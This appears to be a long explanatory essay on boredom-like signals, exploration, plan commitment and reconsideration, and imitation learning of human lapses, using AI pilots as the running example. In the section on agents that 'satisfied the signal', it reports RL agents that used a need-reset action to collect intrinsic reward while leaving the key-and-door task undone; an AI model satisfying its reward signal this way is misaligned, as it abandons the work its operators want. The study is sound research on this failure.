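H is 0 when the robot always chooses the same movement and 1 when all are equally likely. The robot then refuses the situation with probability

p(bored) = 1 − βH

where β, a number from 0 to 1, sets how immune it is to boredom.

Suppose the robot chooses among four movements with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. H is about 0.12, so with β = 0.9 the robot is bored about 89% of the time. If all four movements are equally likely, H is 1 and the robot is bored 10% of the time. Hangl and colleagues set β to 0.8, which raises these figures to 90% and 20%.

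The better the robot knows a task, the more likely it is to refuse it. This is useful during practice but not when landing a plane, where the ideal pilot has nothing left to learn. Raising β would not fix this, because when the robot is completely sure what to do, H is 0 and it refuses every time, whatever the value of β.

The formula also has the opposite weakness, in that the robot is seldom bored by a task it cannot do. If every movement fails, no movement becomes more likely than the rest, so H stays near 1. Hangl and colleagues acknowledge that there is nothing to learn in such a case. Like the reward for surprise, their formula responds to uncertainty whether or not the robot can reduce it.

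After a refusal, the robot plans a short sequence of movements that should turn the book to an orientation it knows less well. It then continues with boredom switched off, so that it can't refuse indefinitely. Hangl and colleagues simulated 1,000 robots using data from the real one. When the robots had five movements to choose from, boredom reduced the attempts needed to reach 90% success from 57 to 52, and when they had twenty, from 217 to 199. They estimate a long-run reduction of about 9%.

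Boredom saved time only if the robot could get from a situation it had mastered to one it had yet to master. The robot could open a closed box but not close an open one, so once it had mastered the open box, it could not set up the closed box for itself.

### Agents that satisfied the signal and left the task undone

A machine rewarded for relieving its boredom may find an easy way to do so. Metoyer tested this danger in November 2026 with a related signal, modelled on needs such as hunger. Such needs build up over time, and the agent gets a reward when it relieves them.

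The main task took place on a small grid, where the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each started at 0.5 and grew a little with every step. Metoyer squared the needs and added them to get a total drive D, which began at 0.75, and the agent earned reward whenever D fell. Such a reward looks safe because it has a ceiling. Over an episode of T steps the rewards add up to

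(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

which can never exceed 0.75. Reaching the goal paid up to 1 more.

The signal helped at first. In one setting, all 20 training runs learned the task with it, compared with 11 of 20 that had only the reward for the goal. Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Across four settings, 2 of 80 runs solved the task with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, none of the 20 runs with the reset succeeded, while all 20 without it did.

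The agents would have earned more reward by solving the task, so the incentive does not explain their behavior. The best solutions Metoyer found used the reset once or twice on the way to the goal and earned at least 1.46 on every layout checked, while the trained agents earned about 0.7. The trained agents kept their needs low throughout and usually picked up the key, but they opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes.

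Metoyer prefers to say that the agents never learned the task. Their actions stayed close to random, and when the needs grew slowly they pressed the reset less often than chance, so it would be too simple to say that they had learned to cheat. One possible reason, which Metoyer did not test, is that an agent acting almost at random presses the reset often enough to collect nearly all the relief available. These frequent rewards may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

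Penalizing the agents for pressing reset solved the problem. They learned the task in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 per press and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1, although Metoyer had predicted that they would keep pressing at the higher penalty.

Even without a reset, agents could satisfy the signal with useless behavior. When the needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 runs ended with the agent picking up the key again and again, though this habit did not last in the second task. The growth of the needs, the part most like boredom, did not speed up learning. Agents whose needs never grew back learned at least as fast, so the benefit probably came from rewarding them once for the key and once for the door.

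Metoyer used two toy worlds and one learning algorithm, but a regulator of engagement like the one Danckert and Elpidorou describe might fail similarly. An agent in a cockpit might find it easier to restore its engagement by rereading its own notes than by checking the fuel.

### Would a perfectly rational agent get bored?

In *In Praise of Boredom*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argues that a rational agent would not develop something like human boredom just because exploring has value. Evolution may have made people seek novelty because it helped them explore, he writes, but they now want a steady supply of it for its own sake. They do not want novelty in everything, and nobody should get bored with breathing or with changing their beliefs when the evidence changes.

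His example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would first put a lot of effort into finding better methods, then search less as further search produced less. Eventually it would repeat the best method it had found indefinitely, without ever becoming bored by the repetition.

One reader replied that this machine stops exploring only because it has run out of things worth finding. In a mostly unexplored space, an efficient agent would avoid revisiting what it had already explored, which would look like boredom. *Against Against Boredom* offers a related defence, comparing boredom to simulated annealing, a search method that deliberately makes some bad moves. Without those moves, the search could get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but far from the best.

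The reply is convincing about behaviour while there is still something to find. In the lever example, the agent has a reason to look again only because the second lever keeps changing and some rounds remain. Human boredom can continue when exploring has no further use, as it did for the people in Geana's game who could not leave, so the reply doesn't show that a rational agent would get bored the way humans do.

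Designers can build either kind of agent. Hou and colleagues write the total reward as r = rᵉ + βrⁱ, where rᵉ is the task reward, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward and β is the weight on rⁱ (a different β from the robot's). An agent trained to maximise this sum treats novelty as an end in itself, much as people do in Yudkowsky's account, and will give up some success at the task for enough novelty. An agent trained only on rᵉ, over a long enough horizon, has reason to explore only as much as helps with the task.

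### Exploring in training and exploring in service

All these forms of artificial boredom rely on failed attempts doing little harm. Hangl's robot could try any movement in any situation partly because it stopped whenever the force on its arms passed a limit, but an aircraft close to the ground has no equivalent safeguard.

The lever example shows how much the size of the loss matters. After four rounds, trying the uncertain lever meant a loss of 1 and a gain of 0.44 for each later round. If the loss were 1,000, the agent would need about 2,300 later rounds to recover it. A large fleet might make a choice that many times, so experimenting in flight could still be worthwhile. But a simulator can supply much of the same knowledge using only some computing time. It can't supply the knowledge of whatever it gets wrong, and learning that in service carries its own risks.

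Engineers can separate exploring from working on tasks. Erraqabi and colleagues let their agent explore before giving it any task, so that it could use what it had learned on later tasks.

An agent that explores only in the simulator and then flies with a frozen policy keeps any habits that the intrinsic reward has produced. If it received a bonus for novelty until the last day of training, it may keep turning to unusual sights in flight, although nothing rewards this any more. Engineers could reduce the bonus to zero well before training ends, so that the agent has time to unlearn habits that no longer earn reward. They could then put a flickering but irrelevant display in the simulated cockpit and check whether the agent keeps watching the altitude.

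## When should an agent keep to its plan, and when should it reconsider?

Even an agent that earns no bonus for novelty sometimes has to abandon its plan. Suppose an agent is flying a cargo aircraft an hour from its destination when fog closes the airport. An agent that flew on regardless would be a bad pilot. One that reconsidered its choice of airport every few seconds would not be much better, because comparing airports would take up the time it needed for flying.

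Commitment is an agent's tendency to carry out its current plan without reconsidering it. Reconsideration is stopping to ask whether the plan or goal is still the right one. Boredom can make people reconsider when an activity stops engaging them, even if nothing relevant to the plan has changed. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed other ways to decide when to reconsider and tested several in simulations.

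### Why an agent needs commitment

Real agents take time to think, and the world can change while they do, so they can't recompute the best action at every instant as an agent with unlimited computing power could.

Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, show how quickly the calculation becomes impossible. In their game, any square of a grid may contain a hole, and an agent scores by moving onto one. A complete policy has to give the best move for every position of the agent and every arrangement of holes. On a grid n squares wide, that makes

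n² × 2^(n²)

different situations. There are 4,608 of them on a grid three squares wide, about 840 million on one five squares wide, and roughly 10¹⁶ on one seven squares wide. Simari and Parsons therefore compared approximations to the best policy with an agent that chose one hole, planned a route to it and reconsidered from time to time. The approximations did better on a grid seven squares wide, but the planning agent did better on one twenty squares wide.

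If a control policy receives only a dozen readings, its problem may be small enough that most of the computing happens during training. It can then reconsider what to do many times a second, but a language-model agent that needs half a minute to compare airports can't reconsider that often.

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman developed a theory in which plans reduce how much an agent with limited time has to think. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. For example, an agent that has decided to land at Denver can work on a definite problem, such as when to start descending, and ignore any option incompatible with landing there. The plan can leave details such as the runway open until the agent needs them. But the agent saves no effort if it keeps reopening the decision, so its plans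 have to resist reconsideration.

In this design, a filter discards options that conflict with the current plan. A second mechanism, the filter override, brings an option back if it meets conditions that designers set in advance. These conditions are event triggers, which interrupt the agent and make it weigh the option against the plan. The agent may well decide to keep the plan.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a blank screen with a replacement picture tube, but on arrival finds that somebody has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering takes a moment and saves a tube, so caution is worthwhile here. In another case, the old tube turns out to be repairable, and repairing it is slightly better than replacing it. Working this out takes so long that Rosie would have done better to fit the new tube and go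 to the next job.

Boldness can also be right or wrong. Suppose Rosie finds a slightly better tube at the site but fits the one it brought. This is a mistake if comparing the tubes would have been quick, but the right choice if the comparison would have kept Rosie from important work. A well-designed agent will therefore sometimes choose an option that it would have rejected after more thought.

Designers can't tune the override to avoid both kinds of mistake, because making it more sensitive means the agent misses fewer important changes but wastes more time deliberating. Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* why no override could be perfect. An override is only useful if it takes much less computation than full deliberation. But if such a test always predicted what deliberation would decide, the agent could use the test alone and never deliberate.

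### Why an agent also needs interrupts

Two decades earlier, Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, asked how a mind that can do only a few things at a time could serve many needs. Much of the time, it can take its goals in turn, but it then needs rules for when to stop pursuing each one. Simon describes four. An agent can stop when it has achieved the goal, when it has done well enough, when it has used up a set amount of time ("impatience"), or when a set of methods has failed ("discouragement"). The last two are named after human moods, but a machine needs only a timer for impatience and a list of failed methods for discouragement. Both rules could help agents that keep working when they should stop.

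Taking goals in turn fails when something can't wait, so Simon says a mind needs an interrupt system. Some process has to keep watch almost continuously while the main activity goes on, and it has to be able to set that activity aside, either for good or until the emergency is over. The altitude chime on Flight 401 provided the monitoring but couldn't make the crew set aside what they were doing.

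Simon thought this mechanism had the properties that people usually associate with emotion. A sudden loud noise, for example, can replace a person's current goals with new ones. He listed three sources of interruption: signs of danger, bodily needs such as hunger, and anxious associations in memory. All three can point to something that needs attention soon, whereas boredom can arise because nothing does.

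### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Interrupts make an agent reconsider, but the agent also needs a rule for when to give up an intention. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) defines three such rules in a formal logic of beliefs, goals and intentions. The table applies them to an agent that intends to land at Denver.

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | Effect on the flight |
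|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has achieved it | It keeps trying to land at Denver, even if the airport has closed |
| Single-minded | it believes it has achieved it, or no longer believes it possible | It gives up Denver on learning that the airport has closed |
| Open-minded | it believes it has achieved it, or no longer has it as a goal | It also gives up Denver if the airline changes the destination |

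An open-minded agent gives up on a closed airport too, because Rao and Georgeff do not let an agent have a goal it believes is impossible.

All three rules depend on the agent's beliefs, which may be false. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent will therefore eventually believe it has succeeded, but it may be wrong. To prove that it will actually achieve what it intends, they also have to assume that its beliefs are true.

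Rao and Georgeff also suggest combining the rules in an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. Such an agent would accept a new destination but would not keep comparing routes to its current one. This seems a reasonable starting point for a pilot-like role, provided that only authorized people can change the agent's goals. Otherwise, being open-minded about ends would make goal drift easier.

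### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

These definitions don't specify how often an agent should check whether its intention is still worth keeping. Researchers studied this in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent pushes tiles into holes for points. Holes appear and disappear while the agent works, so a plan can go out of date before the agent finishes it.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the game by removing the tiles, so that an agent scored by reaching a hole. The agent planned a route to one hole at a time. Bold agents reconsidered only after finishing their current plan, the most cautious agents reconsidered after every step, and others reconsidered at intervals in between. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent took to plan.

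Bold agents generally did better. Cautious agents did as well only when the world changed fast and planning took little time. If making a plan takes as long as four steps, an agent that replans after every step spends four-fifths of its time planning. An agent that can plan instantly can replan after every step without delay, and so turn around as soon as a hole disappears.

A bold agent, however, could walk all the way to a hole that no longer existed. So Kinny and Georgeff tried a bold agent that also replanned when its target vanished. It beat the more cautious agents at every rate of change. It kept most of the time that boldness saves and avoided wasting it on trips to holes that had vanished.

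The trigger had an unusual advantage, though, because the agents automatically had perfect knowledge of the grid, so the bold agent learned at once that its hole had disappeared. An agent in an aircraft has to use sensors and computing time to find out what has changed, and the sensors may be wrong.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. Agents had to keep up their fuel supply, could stockpile tiles as well as fill holes, and earned more if the tiles matched a hole's shape. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it perceived, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before completing its plan.

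More committed agents tended to do better, up to a point beyond which extra commitment made no difference. The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed was largest at intermediate rates of change, and it was statistically clear at all eleven rates except the slowest and the fastest.

In a slow world, few new options came up, and the agent had time to think about those that did. As the world sped up, time spent thinking did more harm, so ignoring distractions helped more. But missing an opportunity also did more harm, because the agent could complete fewer of the tasks on offer and each one mattered more. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly everything, so their results could not differ much. On average, commitment never hurt performance in these experiments, though it might in a world where missing one event could end the run.

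### Letting the agent decide when to reconsider

The designers of these agents fixed their level of commitment in advance. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge had an agent decide while it was running whether to reconsider its plan. They treated deliberation as another action the agent could take. The agent estimates how much better its next action would be if it stopped to think, subtracts what it would lose by the delay, and deliberates only if it expects to gain.

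An exact estimate would take too long, so their Tileworld agent used a short cut. It carried on with its plan if

distance to its chosen hole < average distance to a square ÷ estimated number of new holes

and otherwise reconsidered. The estimate covers holes that have appeared since the agent last deliberated. Suppose the average distance is 12 steps and the agent expects three new holes. The right-hand side is then 4, so an agent two steps from its target carries on and an agent nine steps away reconsiders.

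Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold one and a cautious one on a grid 20 squares wide. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one in slowly changing worlds and worse in quickly changing ones, while the adaptive agent beat both at every rate of change. As planning became slower, the cautious agent's performance fell the most, and the bold agent scored almost as well as the adaptive one but made many more moves.

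The adaptive agent became less committed as the world changed faster. More surprisingly, it also became less committed as planning took longer, even though slow planning is a reason to plan less often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, so its plans go out of date sooner. The short cut also has no term for the time lost to planning, so slower planning could not directly make the agent deliberate less often.

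Cariani doubts that the shortcut measures the value of deliberation very well. For example, it ignores how many points the holes are worth and whether a new one has appeared right beside the agent. The experiment also gave the agent the rate at which holes appeared, and that rate never changed. Elsewhere, conditions can change, as when an aircraft flies from calm air into thunderstorms, and an agent that relied on the earlier rate would then check too seldom.

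### How often should an agent check?

The following calculation uses invented numbers and does not come from any of these papers. It includes a penalty for finding out what has changed, which the simplified Tileworld left out.

Suppose events that need attention arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second. Each costs L per second until the agent notices it, and each check costs c. An agent that checks every T seconds spends c/T per second on checking. An event is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, so it waits T/2 seconds on average. The total cost per second is

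C = c/T + λLT/2

Longer intervals save on checks but leave events waiting longer. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/λL)

With c = 0.5, λ = 0.01 and L = 1, the best interval is 10 seconds. Checks and delays then each add 0.05 per second to the loss, for a total of 0.10. Checking twice or half as often raises the total by only 25%, so the interval doesn't need to be exact.

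Now suppose the agent checks at random times, as it might if its attention wandered away and came back. In the simplest case, a check is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was, and the gaps between checks follow an exponential distribution. If the average gap is T, an event now waits T seconds on average instead of T/2, because more events fall into the long gaps than the short ones. The cost becomes

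C = c/T + λLT

which is lowest when the average gap is about 7 seconds. Even then it is 0.14 per second, about 41% more than with regular checks.

Less extreme irregularity also has a cost. For any pattern of gaps that does not depend on the events, the average wait is

(T/2) × (1 + v²)

where v is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. Regular checks have v = 0, and exponential gaps have v = 1. An agent that wanders and returns therefore finds events later, on average, than one that makes the same number of checks on a schedule.

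The difference can be larger when delay is harmless until a deadline and very harmful after it. For example, an agent might have 10 seconds to respond to each event. If it checks every 10 seconds, it finds every event in time, but if it checks at random times with the same average gap, it finds about 37% of them too late.

The best interval depends on λ and L only through their product. If an engine fire is a hundred times rarer than some lesser fault but does damage a hundred times faster, the agent should check for both equally often.

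Random timing can still help against an opponent who acts when he expects no check. Suppose an intruder needs eight seconds alone with a control panel. If a guard looks every 10 seconds, the intruder can start just after a look and always finish. If the guard looks at random with the same average gap, the intruder gets caught about 55% of the time, whenever he starts. Random timing also helps with a fault that comes and goes in step with regular checks. For faults that aren't timed to the checks in either way, such as most bird strikes and burst pipes, random timing only delays detection. Where it does help, a designer can randomise the checks without letting the agent attend to anything irrelevant.

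### What event triggers miss

The less computing a check takes, the shorter the best interval between checks, and when a check takes almost none, the agent might as well watch continuously. A computer can compare the altitude with its assigned value many times a second, so an event trigger works well for altitude. Checking whether the whole flight plan still makes sense takes much more computing, so the agent has to do that less often.

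Cariani proposes a general way to choose triggers. The agent should reconsider when an alternative looks good enough on at least one feature that the agent can check with very little effort. For instance, an agent flying a plane with a sick passenger might reconsider when it comes within 50 miles of an open airport. The trigger only has to pick out alternatives worth deliberating about, so the agent can wait until it deliberates to check whether the runway is long enough.

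A trigger detects only the conditions its designers thought of, and only if the sensor behind it works. It can also miss slow changes. A fuel leak, for example, may leave every reading within its normal range for an hour while making the destination steadily harder to reach. Sometimes the problem is that an expected event has not happened, such as a controller calling back with permission to descend. A timer can detect this, but only if someone has decided how long to wait.

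Regular reviews of the whole plan can catch some of these cases. Cariani objects that reconsideration should depend on how the agent or its surroundings have changed, not on how much time has passed. That is a good argument for adding triggers but a weaker one against also keeping a schedule, because an agent that relies only on triggers will never review a problem for which it has none. Scheduled reviews have to be broad, because a review that only repeats the triggers' comparisons will miss the same things.

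### Stability and flexibility in the mind

Psychologists study a similar problem in people. Musslick and Cohen's *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* defines cognitive stability as the ability to pursue a task successfully despite distraction, and cognitive flexibility as the ability to adapt quickly when the task changes. In a typical test of stability, people see the word "green" printed in red and have to name the ink colour. The more the word slows them down, the less stable they are. To test flexibility, experimenters tell people to switch between naming the ink colour and reading the word, and measure how much slower they are just after a switch.

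Musslick and Cohen asked why people don't concentrate as hard as they can on a task they have already chosen. They proposed that concentrating hard on one task makes it harder to switch to the next. Musslick, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints associated with cognitive control and the stability-flexibility dilemma*, had shown how this could happen in a small neural network.

The network has two control units, one for each task. Each unit excites itself and inhibits the other, so one task tends to stay active until a cue activates the other. The more active a unit is, the more weight the network gives to information relevant to its task. A unit's activity is

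1 / (1 + e^(−g × input))

where g, the gain, sets how strongly the unit responds. With an input of 1, a unit has an activity of 0.73 at a gain of 1 and 0.95 at a gain of 3. With an input of −1, the figures are 0.27 and 0.05. Higher gain thus makes the network favour the current task more strongly, but it also moves the two states further apart.

Musslick and Cohen compare the states to two wells with a ball in one of them. A deeper well keeps the ball in place when something knocks it, but also makes it harder to move the ball to the other well on purpose.

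In simulations, networks with higher gain were faster and more accurate overall and were less affected by conflicting information, but they lost more speed and accuracy after a task switch. When Musslick and colleagues varied the chance of a switch between blocks of trials from 10% to 90%, the gain that gave the highest accuracy fell as switches became more frequent. This resembles the Tileworld result that agents should reconsider more in a world that changes faster. But Tileworld agents lose time by deliberating, while the network is slow to switch because its previous activity persists.

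The evidence that human minds face a general trade-off between stability and flexibility is mixed. Mayr and Grätz (2024), in *Does cognitive control have a general stability/flexibility tradeoff problem?*, call that evidence "surprisingly brittle". In one experiment they review, researchers tracked people's eyes to see when they looked at information for the wrong task. If there were a simple trade-off, people would find it harder to switch tasks when they were resisting distraction well, but they found it easier. Studies comparing different people have mostly found that stability and flexibility either go together or are unrelated. Three experiments in a Duke University dissertation, *Behavioral and Computational Mechanisms of Independent Cognitive Stability and Flexibility Adaptation*, showed that people can adjust the two independently.

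Mayr and Grätz suggest that the mind may store tasks as places on something like a map. A more detailed map would make it easier to tell tasks apart and to find the next one. If they are right, better knowledge of the tasks could improve both stability and flexibility, which no gain setting in Musslick's network could do.

Even in a network with the trade-off, the gain can change over time. Musslick and Cohen describe a possible solution called gating, which keeps the current task strongly active until a switch is needed and only then weakens it. An event trigger could open such a gate in an artificial agent. The trade-off also depends on tasks having to take turns, and a computer can often monitor for new events separately from flying the aircraft. The agent could then stay committed to its descent and still respond quickly to a fire warning. But the system still has to recognise when to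 switch, and Musslick and Cohen describe learning to do this well as a current research direction for both brains and machines.

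## Should an agent that learns from people copy their lapses?

An agent could learn to fly, including when to switch tasks, by copying skilled pilots. But pilots' attention wanders, so recordings of their flights include late corrections and missed calls. Whether the agent copies these lapses depends largely on whether pilots tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. For some jobs it should copy them, such as playing the part of a human pilot in a test.

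### Fitting a policy to recorded control

Imitation learning trains a policy on examples of somebody doing the task. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record each situation s and the action a that the person took, then adjust the policy π to minimise

Σ (π(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²

The best fit is the average action people took in each situation. Each recorded action can be written as

a = a*(s) + b(s) + ε

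where a* is the right action, b is an error that people share in that situation, and ε is a random error that averages zero. Suppose an aircraft is slightly low and needs 2 degrees of elevator. If pilots' inputs scatter around 2 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 inputs will typically be within about 0.1 of the right value. If they all tend to pull half a degree too much, more recordings will only make the clone surer of the wrong answer.

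The recordings contain control movements but not thoughts, so a clone can copy only the effects of a daydream, such as a late or missed action.

Some actions, such as a pilot's callout, can't be averaged because they either happen or don't. The airline pilots in Casner and Schooler's simulator made most altitude callouts when they were only monitoring, but fewer than half when they were busy with something else. A clone that chose at random in the same proportions would miss as many as they did. One that always chose the more common response would make every callout while monitoring and none while busy. If its designers left out whether the pilot was busy, that second clone would make every callout, because the pilots made most of them overall.

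### The clean-up effect

*Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) describes an autopilot built by this method. Three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times along a set route, from take-off through two turns to a landing. A program then turned about 90,000 recorded events into decision trees, which are nested if-then rules (Sammut, 1996, *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*). Each pilot's clone had one tree for each of four controls in each of seven stages of the flight. One take-off rule, for example, was to pull back on the stick until the nose was more than 4 degrees up.

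The researchers then pruned the trees until the rules could no longer fly the aircraft, and kept the smallest set that could. The resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had seen something similar in 1990 when they cloned people balancing a pole, and the researchers called it a "clean-up effect". According to Sammut, every flight log contains stray actions caused by human inconsistency, and corrections needed only because the pilot was inattentive. These form no consistent pattern, so pruning removes them. Experiments with a simulated container crane also produced a clone that outperformed its trainer.

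The smooth flying is weaker evidence than it seems, because the autopilot set each control to an average of its recent values, which would have smoothed out jerky control movements too. The researchers also deliberately copied one human limitation, the delay in responding. People take a second or more to respond, so the program paired each action with the situation a little earlier, and the autopilot had to wait just as long before acting.

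The clones were also brittle. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, warn that a clone can fail entirely in a situation outside its training data. A pilot who has levelled off in calm air has nothing more to do, so the recordings contain few examples of returning to the right altitude. Arentz found in 1994 that adding random disturbances to the simulator produced more robust clones. Brittleness is still a concern in imitation learning because a small error can put a clone in a situation its teachers seldom encountered, where it is likely to make another error (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

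A pilot's lapse, like a gust of wind, can give an agent a recovery to learn from. If the pilot lets the aircraft sink 200 feet and then climbs back, the recording includes a correction that a perfect flight would lack. Designers who threw out the whole flight because of the lapse would also lose the correction. They could instead cut the minutes when the aircraft was sinking and train the agent on the climb back.

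### Learning from many people

Sammut and colleagues trained each clone on a single pilot. Copying many people can remove more errors, if the people make different ones. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained programs similar to language models to predict the next move in online chess games. Programs trained only on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached about 1500 when they nearly always played the move they predicted as most likely. This works like a vote, in which the sensible move that most players would make outweighs one player's blunder. Choosing moves in proportion to their probability did not produce this gain. A program trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data.

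A model can learn the right answer even when most of the people it learns from are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a set of facts and simulated 100 experts, each of whom had only 20% of them right. A model trained on the experts' text answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the wrong answers were scattered and the right one was still the most common. Abreu and colleagues add that real people who are not experts often share misconceptions, which choosing the most common answer would preserve. Pilots also share some lapses, since interruptions make many of them miss the same kind of callout.

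Voting also works badly when people do the job in different but equally good ways. One pilot holds altitude with the throttle and another with the elevator, so Sammut and colleagues kept each pilot's data separate. If two pilots steer around a tower on opposite sides, averaging their steering would take the aircraft into the tower.

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to put a square nut on a rod, using recordings from two experienced and two inexperienced human operators. With 100 recordings, policies trained on the experienced pair succeeded 55% of the time within 25 seconds and 57% within 100 seconds. Policies trained on the inexperienced pair succeeded only 35% of the time within 25 seconds, but nearly caught up within 100 seconds, at 52%. When the robot needed only one grasp, these policies took 1.95 times as long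 to finish as the others. The inexperienced operators had themselves taken 1.74 times as long as the experienced ones. Their slowness was consistent, so the policies learned it. Mixing the two groups' recordings equally gave a success rate of only 47% within 100 seconds, lower than using the inexperienced pair's recordings alone.

### How a pause becomes a stall

Copying can also make a brief human hesitation continue indefinitely. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) found that robots often stopped moving just before a difficult step, such as grasping a glass, where the people who trained them had paused.

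Suppose an operator holds still for 20 time steps while she judges the distance, then closes the gripper. Of the 21 actions recorded in that position, 20 are "stay still". A policy that picks the most common action recorded for its current position will stay still, and because its position hasn't changed, it will keep doing so. The recording doesn't show that the operator moved because she had finished judging the distance.

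One remedy is to cut the pauses out. *MoMaGen* (2025) describes removing stretches in which none of the robot's joints moved much over five steps. Chen and colleagues warn that this can make a robot less precise, and that the pauses carry information because they mark the hard parts of the task. When their robot stalled, they nudged it back towards its starting position and let it try again. This raised success rates by 5 to 10 percentage points in simulated tasks and by 15 to 35 points when a real robot hand plugged in a connector.

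These pauses probably reflected care rather than inattention, but both look like inactivity in a log. The problem is worse in a role like a pilot's, where doing nothing is usually right. Filtering out every quiet stretch of a night flight would remove most of the flight, and an agent trained on the rest might adjust the controls unnecessarily.

Filtering out bad demonstrations is also difficult. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) deliberately spoiled 40% of the demonstrations for a simulated pick-and-place robot. Shaky movements, detours and early endings cut success from 72% to 55%, so 150 demonstrations were not enough to average out these errors. When the spoiled demonstrations instead showed the object being dropped on the way, success fell from 63% to 36%, and the best filter recovered only about a third of the loss. Filters based only on the control movements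 didn't help, because letting go of an object is a normal movement made in the wrong place. The results come from three training runs per condition in a very simple simulator.

In a second study, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) used a set of demonstrations in which most contained the mistake. A robot trained on only the 16 good demonstrations succeeded 93% of the time, but adding 64 demonstrations of dropping the bowl reduced this to 3%. Some filters seemed to restore nearly all the success, but it is hard to see why, since they kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations, at least 44 of which must have been bad. *CuraEval* (2026) tested filters on recordings of real operators with mixed skills, and none clearly beat training on everything.

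For a pilot-like agent, it would be safer to identify lapses by comparing what people did with what procedure required. If procedure requires a callout 1,000 feet before the assigned altitude, a program can find every missed callout in the log and insert the correct one. Subtler judgments, such as how soon to ask about worsening weather, have no such rule, so for those the agent would still learn what its teachers usually did.

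### Does a difference in gaze show a lapse?

An agent trained to copy attentive pilots might also notice when another pilot is not paying attention. *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, Air-Guardian, built by researchers at MIT. They trained it by behaviour cloning on two hours of expert flying in a simulator, where the aircraft had to follow waypoints through a canyon.

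The system compares where the pilot is looking, measured by an eye tracker, with a saliency map of the guardian's network. This map shows which parts of the image most affect the network's output. The system reduces the map to one point, its weighted centre

d = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where xᵢ is the position of a pixel and wᵢ its weight. If this point is further from the pilot's gaze than a set threshold, the guardian takes over the controls. Otherwise the pilot flies. (The inequality is the other way round in the paper's printed equation, but the text makes the intention clear.)

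Six people with no training in the task each flew ten rounds with the guardian and ten without. They crashed in 46% of flights without it and 23% with it. In a field test, six people flew a real drone towards a chair. With the guardian on, the drone's top speed was about 30% lower and it strayed about 17% less from the straight line to the chair.

The combination flew better than these novices, but the results don't show that it detected their lapses. Yin and colleagues chose untrained people because the guardian was no better than a professional pilot. If it was better than a novice, it might have prevented crashes even by taking over at random. They did not report a comparison with random takeovers of the same total length, which would have tested this. In at least part of the drone work, they also took the "pilot's" attention from a network trained to imitate a pilot, which could not reveal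 a lapse by the person flying.

A single centre point can also be misleading. Suppose the guardian's map gives equal weight to an obstacle at position 20 across the screen and a waypoint at 80, which puts its centre at 50. If the guardian takes over whenever the pilot's gaze is more than 25 from the centre, it would take control from a pilot looking straight at the obstacle but not from one staring at the empty space between the two. Yin and colleagues reduced this problem with a type of network whose map tended to highlight only the goal. But a pilot who was rightly watching something else would then seem inattentive.

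Gaze is an imperfect sign of attention even when the map is good. A pilot can daydream while looking at the right instrument, or look away from the runway to check a warning light. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't check what the pilot is doing when pilot and system agree on where to look. When they differ, the system could reasonably ask a question or sound a chime, since a false alarm would do little harm. It needs more evidence before taking the controls, such as a flight path that is becoming dangerous. The pilot also has to notice when the system takes over, and MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* reports feedback that the system needed a more intuitive sign of when the guardian was in control.

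### Simulated people who need to err

When an agent simulates a person, the clean-up effect is a fault. Engineers who test an automatic braking system need simulated drivers who sometimes brake late. An airline might want a simulated first officer who misses some callouts, so that captains learn to check. If the simulated person always took the most common action, the test would be unrealistically easy.

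The lapses also have to come at realistic times. If two pilots each miss a quarter of callouts and their lapses are independent, they will both miss the same callout about 6% of the time. If the same interruptions always distract both pilots, that rises to 25%. A simulator that added lapses at random would produce the 6% figure and could make a two-pilot crew seem four times safer than it was.

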